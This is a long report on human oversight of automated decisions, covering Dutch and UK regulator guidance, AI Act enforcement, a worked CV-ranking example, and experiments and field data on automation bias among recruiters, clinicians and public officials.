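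The draft goes beyond the 2017 test in several ways. The AP considers intervention less meaningful if a person only checks a finished result, especially if nobody can explain how the system reached it. It warns that reviewers may be unable to defend their own judgment against a precise number. For example, an interviewer may think an applicant lacks leadership qualities but begin to doubt this because software rated the applicant's cover letter 9 for leadership. The AP also warns that reviewers tend to stick to what they see first, so a recruiter who sees the score before the CV may read the CV differently.

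The ICO's guidance on AI is similar but shorter. Reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must be able to override it and must weigh it alongside all the available input data and other relevant factors. The ICO wrote this guidance under the old Article 22 and in 2025 marked it as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. The criteria remain useful because organisations still have to know which of their decisions count as solely automated under that Act.

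In advice from October 2024, which the Tweede Kamer (2025) published in a ministerial answer, the AP accepted that the Dutch tax, benefits and customs authorities may let software choose which cases a human will examine. They may use this automated risk selection without a specific legal basis if it only helps them decide whether to make enquiries, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling.

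An employer whose software selects the CVs that a recruiter reads could rely on the AP's reasoning only if someone also considered the low-ranked applications before rejecting them. A taxpayer whom the tax software does not select is left alone, but an applicant whose CV is not selected loses the chance of a job without anyone considering the application.

### What an inspector could ask the employer

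The table below turns some of the AP's questions into requests that an inspector could make about the CV ranker.

| Subject | Records to request | Questions for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Vacancies and applications per recruiter, and any targets | How many applications must you finish in a day? |
| Time per case | Times at which recruiters opened CVs and sent rejections | What did you look at before rejecting this applicant? |
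| Access to the full file | User permissions and a copy of the screen | What do you see first? Can you ask an applicant for missing information? |
| Power to depart from the ranking | The written procedure and a list of all departures | How would you invite the person in 150th place? When did you last do something like that? |
| Consequences of departing | Appraisals, bonus rules and error reports | What happens if you invite a low-ranked applicant who turns out badly? |
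| Knowledge of the system | Training material and known error rates | When does the ranker give a good applicant a low score? |

The inspector should interview recruiters without their managers present and compare their answers with the records. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber's written protocols unconvincing, and an employer's written procedure may also differ from what its staff do.

Suppose one recruiter handles six vacancies a month with 212 applicants each, and has 40 hours to read the 1,272 applications. That is slightly less than two minutes for each, which might be enough for a first look at a CV. The AP sets no minimum time, because a decision with less serious effects may need less. But suppose the logs show that the recruiter opened only the top twenty CVs for each vacancy, and that nobody opened the other 1,152. An inspector who asked only about workload would miss this,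 because the recruiter had enough time and the employer used it badly.

**Access to the full file.** The recruiter can open any CV, so the employer formally meets this criterion. The inspector would still check whether the recruiter can use information that the ranker did not have. In another of the AP's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a human sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A recruiter who is not allowed to phone an applicant about a gap in employment cannot make a similar correction.

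**Power to depart from the ranking.** If the recruiter invites five people for each vacancy, they send 360 invitations a year. If all 360 went to people in the top twenty, the ranking probably decided the outcome for everyone else. If 30 went to people ranked lower, the recruiter sometimes makes a difference, though the inspector should check whether the recruiter really reconsidered these candidates or, for instance, was doing favours for colleagues' friends. A low rate of departures can also mean that the ranker is good, and the AP treats the rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

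Planting errors can help distinguish between these explanations. The AP suggests that organisations occasionally insert misleading data or outputs and see whether reviewers notice. The employer could add twenty invented CVs from strong applicants, using a layout that the software is known to misread. A recruiter who reads only the top of the list would miss nearly all of them, however accurate the ranker normally is. The employer would have to remove the invented applicants before they took interview places from real ones. It should also tell recruiters about these tests and their purpose, because the AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm.

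**Consequences of departing from the ranking.** In the AP's view, reviewers should not be punished for mistakes they make when overruling the system, but the organisation must still be able to check the quality of their work. The AP cites the Polish employment service, whose staff rarely corrected an algorithm's classification of jobseekers, partly because a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* shows that the EU institutions' own data-protection supervisor uses the same example and also blames excessive workloads and unclear guidelines. The inspector should check whether the employer blames recruiters more for a failed hire when they depart from the ranking. If a manager asks for an explanation when a recruit ranked 150th fails, but not when one ranked third does, a sensible recruiter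 will follow the ranking.

In this example, the authority would probably need only the second row of the table. The 1,152 rejections in which nobody opened the CV look solely automated, so the employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The other rows matter more for an employer whose recruiters open every CV.

### What AI Act regulators will be able to add

From December 2027, the market surveillance authority will be able to check whether an employer complies with Article 26, even if a recruiter reads every CV.

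The authority will also have stronger powers to examine the ranker. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, where relevant and necessary. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests and checks have proved insufficient. Under the general market surveillance regulation, it can also acquire a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it.

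This would let the authority run a test that few applicants could arrange. It could give the ranker 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in first name, or only in a year of parental leave, and compare the scores. If the ranker consistently gave one version lower scores, the authority would have evidence of a fault without waiting for a complaint, and could use the Article 79 powers described earlier.

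Such a test cannot show whether the recruiter corrects the ranker's mistakes. People who read every CV carefully may limit the harm a biased ranker does, and a ranker can be fair even if nobody oversees it. The authority would still need interviews and the employer's records to assess compliance with Article 26(2).

### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. They have chosen different models. For example, Spain created a specialised agency, while Ireland divided the work among existing regulators. Article 70 also requires the authorities to have enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and such people are expensive to hire.

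The Dutch data-protection authority (AP) is one of the more active in this field, but its budget is due to fall while its workload grows. It received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than the year before (Monterie, 2026, *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). These cover all of privacy law, so only some will concern automated decisions. For 2027 the government plans to give the AP EUR 56.8 million, EUR 3.1 million less than in 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). In 2024 the AP and the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure recommended that the AP also supervise most Annex III systems. If it does, it will need people who can test software in addition to those who handle complaints.

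Cooperation between regulators is another weak point. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission for a legal basis that would let regulators in different fields exchange information. It also warned that complaints were increasing, partly because of AI, and straining the authorities. Without such a legal basis, a data-protection authority that finds that nobody reads low-ranked CVs may be unable to pass its file to the authority responsible for the AI system that ranked them.

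Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the authorities have until December 2027 to recruit and train staff. According to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026), the AP is already telling organisations to prepare for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some of them must carry out from that date. An authority with few engineers may well start by reading these assessments, although most private employers that rank CVs will not have to write one.

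## Experiments on whether people can oversee AI and use explanations

An inspector can tell from the logs that a recruiter opened every CV. It is much harder to tell whether the recruiter would have noticed a wrong score, because often nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Many experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. Researchers ask people to decide the cases with and without AI advice, make sure some of the advice is wrong, and count the errors people catch and the errors they introduce.

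### How researchers measure oversight

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, explains that automation bias takes two forms. People follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice.

Researchers measure a reviewer's sensitivity and threshold separately. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, and the threshold is how much doubt the reviewer needs before overriding the system. Counting caught errors is not enough, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but also reject every correct output. Both measures come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to overseers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

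Suppose the CV ranker recommends an interview or a rejection for each of 100 applicants, and 20 of its recommendations are wrong. Three recruiters review the same list:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | Right outputs overridden (of 80) | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Recruiter A | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Recruiter B | 18 | 24 | 26 |
| Recruiter C | 5 | 20 | 35 |

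The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, F is the same share for right outputs, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. H and F are 70% and 10% for A, and 90% and 30% for B. Both have a d′ of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but B has a lower threshold for overriding and overrides more of both. C overrides a quarter of the wrong outputs and a quarter of the right ones, so C has a d′ of zero, which means no sensitivity.

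Only A improves on the ranker. B might still be the better overseer if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary override. C overrides slightly more often than A, so the override rate alone does not show who oversees well.

Total accuracy can also hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people test hypotheses. Participants were about equally accurate with both, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a conclusion.

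### Professionals who received biased recommendations

The experiment closest to the CV ranker comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

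About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account, strongly favouring men and somewhat less strongly favouring Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence was enough to change who was hired. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

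Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely, so they rejected much useful advice, yet they still let the bias affect their decisions. This suggests poor ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones more than excessive trust. The payments averaged only about EUR 4 to 6, and the professionals knew just six facts about each applicant, so they had little to check the recommendations against. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

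A US hiring experiment from 2025 found a larger effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people a job description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or its recommendations were unbiased. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

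The two experiments' results may differ so much because Wilson and colleagues made the candidates about equally qualified. Following the AI did not mean choosing a clearly worse candidate, and the discrimination was visible only across many choices. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had reasons of their own to disagree with the AI.

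An earlier paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, but the civil servants in the third did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Warning the European professionals did not make them follow the biased AI less, so a national scandal may be more effective than written instructions.

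### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Medical experiments usually have clearer right answers. In one, researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to diagnose 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI and once without, two weeks apart. Half the clinicians started with the AI. The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

The experiment produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses. In 833 of them, correct AI advice turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one. In 132, wrong advice turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one. These 132 cases made up 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with the AI, a share that is high partly because the AI had removed most of the other errors. The interviews give more reason to worry about relying on awareness as a safeguard. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to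 rely on the system completely, yet all 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

Other studies found much more harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

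Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The errors lowered scores even though consulting the AI was voluntary.

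Wrong advice does not always have such a large effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold only 67 times. In 29 of these cases they corrected a wrong answer, and in 38 they abandoned a correct one, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

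Oversight worked better in a recent trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of its answers. They usually spotted it, and cardiologists who used the model made fewer errors overall. The mistakes were the model's own, and the cardiologists often described them as mild. They could also question the model, which would then correct itself, whereas a recruiter cannot question a score of 0.41 from a CV ranker in this way.

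### Whether people and AI do better together

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked more than 500 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but less accurate predictions than the score alone. They were poor at judging the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions. The score also raised their estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white defendants, and lowered them more for white defendants than for black defendants.

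*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

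Trials with language models have since produced a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, while the model alone did better than the physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion first or second, but the combination was not reliably better than the AI alone. Meta-analyses from 2026 find that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors without one, though many of the studies they include are at risk of bias.

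Part of the reason is that people ignore good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 20% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

The clinicians in the knee scan study did much better. On roughly the same measure, they switched to the AI's answer in about 97% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and in about 24% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. This corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for the averages in Berger and colleagues. One likely reason is that their screen showed the AI's confidence as both a number and a colour. People seem able to oversee an AI reasonably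 well if something helps them recognise the doubtful cases.

### Remedies for automation bias

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested only some of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which examined existing reviews in 2026, found that the reviews mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well those remedies work. However, individual experiments have tested several.

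Training is the most obvious remedy, and the AI Act requires it for overseers. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have helped. Every participant had taken it, so the experiment could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In the US hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. That is encouraging for such a cheap measure, but the test came immediately before the task, so its effect may not last until a recruiter's next vacancy.

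Another approach is to let people experience the system's failures. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of an automated aid during training for a simulated control room. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The result supports the Dutch regulator's suggestion of planting errors among real cases. *Check the box!*, an experiment on preselecting job applicants with AI, found that how thoroughly people checked the advice affected the quality of their decisions.

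The system can also show reviewers which recommendations to check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 trained physicians on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The group that also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light combined ratings from three language models by different developers, so the physicians were partly relying on one set of AIs to check another. In hiring, a recruiter using such a system would see a green light on a wrong recommendation if all of the models misread the same unusual CV.

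A more drastic version hides doubtful outputs. The Beijing researchers estimated that this would have reduced the clinicians' automation bias by 41.7%, assuming that clinicians would then have decided as they did without AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation from January 2026, also found that hiding predictions often improved joint performance, though showing everything was better when the AI was stronger than the human. Neither result comes from people who worked with such a system.

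### Deciding before seeing the output

If reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's advice, the advice cannot influence that initial view. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this step and similar ones in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People followed wrong advice less often with these steps than when they saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. An employer that introduces such a step can therefore expect recruiters to look for ways around it.

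Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's advice. A human and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than showing people the advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The researchers calculated this result from existing decisions and did not run the method in a workplace.

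The arithmetic is simple enough to apply to the CV ranker. Suppose recruiters judge 70% of applicants correctly, the ranker judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The method gives the right result in three situations:

- the first recruiter and the ranker are both right (0.7 × 0.8 = 56%);
- only the first recruiter is right, and the second agrees (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = about 10%);
- only the ranker is right, and the second recruiter agrees with it (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = about 17%).

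The total is about 83%. If the recruiters instead saw the ranker's advice and used it like the average participant in the ten datasets, they would be right about 75% of the time, which is worse than the ranker alone.

However, the method is worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the task the law assigns to overseers. When the AI was wrong in the ten datasets, the method gave the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the advice. It was still more accurate overall because it did better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. An employer that adopted it would make fewer mistakes in total but let more of the ranker's mistakes through. The employer would also need a second recruiter for many applicants, since between 22% and 49% of cases in the datasets required a second person.

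### Explanations shown to reviewers

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations of a system's output help reviewers catch more errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check an explanation that points to a missing qualification in a CV, but not one that lists numerical weights.

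*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of AI advice on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without AI. The step-by-step group was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the control group.

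The list of alternative diagnoses did most harm when the model was wrong. When both the model's first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in each of the other two AI groups. This is a useful warning to designers, who might expect a list of alternatives to encourage radiologists to think.

The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the main result suggests. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only an answer, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They note that this also removed the cases where the format could matter most.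 The radiologists in the step-by-step group saw only four wrong diagnoses each, a small number for measuring how well people catch errors.

Other studies are less encouraging. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports an earlier experiment in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that deliberately biased AI did to clinicians' accuracy. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased output greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from a language model, and that adding the model's reasoning did not solve the problem. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern across 16 experimental conditions with explanations.

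### How far the results apply at work

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, so they cannot show how a recruiter behaves after using the same ranker for a year, by which time the recruiter may have learned its weaknesses or stopped paying attention. Participants also know that they are being studied, and a wrong answer has few consequences for them. A recruiter may have stronger reasons to be careful, or may be under pressure from a manager to fill the vacancy quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so no single percentage describes it.

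Researchers also planted the errors, putting them in half of the recommendations in Pakistan and in 30% of the later mammograms. This produces enough data from a small group, but real systems may fail much less often. People who constantly meet errors may become suspicious, in which case the experiments overstate how many errors reviewers would catch at work. But planted errors may be more persuasive than natural ones, which would make the experiments understate it.

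Many of the models are also out of date. GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o are well behind the systems available in late 2026, and several older experiments used simple statistical models. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but it is no easier to oversee. Suppose a new ranker makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and Recruiter A still overrides 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. A would correct 14 errors and introduce 98. The same review that reduced the old ranker's errors by almost a third would increase the new one's from 20 to 104. A would have to override far less often, and might then miss the few errors that remain.

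The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting error rates, and none of them can be used to estimate how many wrong rejections a particular employer's recruiters would catch. They do seem to show that biased recommendations can influence experienced professionals and that a warning alone gives little protection.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on such evidence and a review of 41 policies to identify two flaws. First, people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, because a human is nominally in charge anyway, governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm. If the ranker discriminates, for example, the vendor can blame the recruiter who confirmed the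 rejection, although the recruiter had little chance of noticing the discrimination.

The first claim is too general. The cardiologists caught most of AMIE's significant errors, and the clinicians reviewing knee scans resisted most wrong advice. But these were specialists with good information about each case, and few recruiters reviewing a ranked list have comparable expertise and information.

The second claim is about institutions, so experiments on individual reviewers do not test it. It has some indirect support, because people tend to trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, whether or not that human is effective. The objection applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, which rewards organisations for involving a human, than to the AI Act, which does not.

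Green proposes "institutional oversight" to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Johann Laux also assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes checking them the way democracies check officials. Overseers should give reasons, decide in groups, serve for limited periods and be open to review by others. For the employer, this could mean that a second HR manager regularly re-examines a sample of the first one's decisions. This would help against carelessness and favouritism, but it would help less if both managers tend to miss the same problems.

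A newer reply, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), treats oversight as something to design and measure. It defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three roles: checking individual outputs, looking for patterns over time and enforcing the rules. An organisation would document who does what, what information they have and how they can intervene.

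People may need this guidance because overseeing is an unfamiliar job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves. Some later switched to checking borderline results or the kinds of answers they expected the AI to misjudge. A recruiter with 212 CVs would probably have to make the same change.

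These replies concede much of Green's case. The EDPS (2025), the data-protection supervisor of the EU institutions, also considers many common assumptions about human monitoring too optimistic. The main remaining disagreement is about timing, since Green wants evidence before an agency adopts a system, while a framework for better oversight can be applied to one already in use. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum, standards for testing compliance with the oversight requirements in Article 14 are still being developed. If these standards require only documents and a stop button, Green's criticism will apply to them too. A better test would give an employer's recruiters old applications for which the system's errors are known, and measure how many errors they catch and how many correct results they overturn.

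### Explanations given to affected persons

A rejected applicant needs different things from an explanation than a reviewer does. The applicant sees only one case but knows it better than anyone, and may notice that the software missed a job on their CV. Fewer experiments involve people in this position than involve reviewers, and most of those experiments measure understanding or perceived fairness.

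Explanations can improve understanding. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants saw counterfactual explanations, like those in the better of the two letters to the rejected applicant. They predicted later decisions more accurately than people who received no explanation. They were no more accurate than people who were told the cause of each result, but they were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more. An organisation that asked applicants only whether they liked its letter would therefore learn little about whether they had understood it.

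Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, showed people how an algorithm assessed university applicants. Participants understood the algorithm better if they could change an applicant's details and see how the assessment changed, although exploring it this way took more time. Better understanding did not make them trust the algorithm more. An employer could offer rejected applicants a similar tool, but vendors may fear that people would use it to work out how to get a high score.

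More detail can make people worse at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants used the model but had no personal stake in the result. Applicants checking facts about themselves might do better, especially if the letter shows what the software extracted from their CV.

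People also value being able to contest a decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described a loan decision to 267 people and varied what the lender offered. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. If that holds for real job applicants, telling them that a recruiter supervised the software may reassure them less than employers expect.

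None of these four experiments gave participants a real decision they could appeal, so they do not show whether explanations help people contest decisions successfully. A large employer could find out by randomly sending some rejected applicants a letter that meets the legal minimum and others a more detailed one with the extracted text. Recruiters who did not know which letter an applicant had received would review every challenge. The employer would also need someone independent to check a sample of applicants who did not challenge their rejection, because a letter that led people to accept wrong rejections would otherwise look like a success.

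## What studies of systems in use show about reviewers and disclosure

Organisations that use AI systems rarely know how many wrong outputs their reviewers catch, but some record how often staff change an output. The best-known European figures, from job centres, prisons and police stations, all show that staff rarely did so.

| System | Who reviews | Outputs changed | Period | Basis of the figure |
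|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling of unemployed people | Job-centre clerks | Just under 1% | Soon after the launch in 2014 | Early statistics, without the number of profiles |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Prison staff | 1%, or up to 5% | Around 2021 | Two interviews with the same official |
| VioGén, Spanish police | Police officers | About 5%, all upwards | 2014 and 2024 | A study, and a later statement by officials |

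### Where the figures come from

The Polish system sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the result. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, attributes the low override rate to lack of time and fear of supervisors, much as the data-protection regulators did. The override figure may come from a 2015 report by the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, which used interviews and statistics from 100 labour offices.

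A national average also hides differences between offices. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. If 90 of 100 equally busy offices never overrode the system and the other 10 overrode 10% of its results, the average would still be 1%.

RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things, and its ratings go into the reports that judges read before deciding on parole. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told *El País* that staff changed the rating in only 1% of cases (Pascual 2021, *RisCanvi*). He also said, in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, that the algorithm's result matched that of the staff who validate it in 95% of cases, "if not more".

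The two statements are compatible, but they allow for a wide range in how many ratings staff change. RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024). If staff assess each person twice a year, they change about 150 ratings a year at a rate of 1% and about 770 at 5%. The head of the auditing firm Eticas told Desmarais that no inside data exist on how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

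VioGén estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and the police base the woman's protection on the rating. In a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Officials gave the *New York Times* the same percentage ten years later, in an article reprinted by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) puts the share of changed ratings at about 5% and cites a 2022 audit.

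Some of these figures may repeat one old measurement. All of them predate the current system, since Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024 and a new police protocol in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). No override rate for the new version appears to be public.

Officers can raise a VioGén rating but cannot lower it. The 95% therefore includes officers who thought a rating was too high but could not change it. The obvious reason for the restriction is that a woman could be killed if her rating were wrongly lowered. But the restriction makes VioGén's rate not comparable with the other two. A rule like this would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, under which overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output where appropriate.

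### Two recruiters with the same override rate

Even an accurate, recent override rate would prove little. Suppose a CV ranker makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two recruiters each review all 1,000.

| | Recruiter D | Recruiter E |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 | 10 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 30 | 50 |

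Recruiters D and E each override 2% of the recommendations. D removes two-fifths of the errors, while E leaves as many as there would have been without review.

To tell D and E apart, the employer could ask an experienced colleague to judge the 40 overridden cases without knowing what the ranker or the recruiters had decided. If the colleague's judgment is reliable, it will support all of D's overrides but only half of E's. Checking accepted recommendations is a much weaker test, because the error rates are similar. Each recruiter accepted 980, of which 30 of D's (3.1%) and 40 of E's (4.1%) are wrong. To detect that difference reliably, the employer would need a random sample of more than 5,000 accepted recommendations from each recruiter. It should still check some of them, because it cannot otherwise estimate how many errors remain.

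Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so the override rate puts an upper limit on how many errors they corrected. If the Polish system put 5% of people in the wrong group and clerks changed 1% of the results, the clerks left at least four-fifths of the errors uncorrected. The true error rate is unknown, but it was probably not close to zero, because Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

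### Checking overrides against what happened later

Errors in risk ratings are hard to define, because a prisoner whom RisCanvi correctly rates as high-risk may still never reoffend. A researcher cited by AlgorithmWatch calculated from official 2014 data that more than four in five of the system's predictions of reoffending did not come true. A validator who approved all of those ratings was not necessarily careless, because a 20% risk can be high compared with that of other prisoners.

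According to Martínez Cristóbal, a 2024 audit by the data firm Dribia found that even the full version of RisCanvi failed to flag 72% of those who went on to reoffend violently. Staff accept at least 95% of the ratings, so they cannot be correcting most of these misses, although they might have had no way of recognising them at the time.

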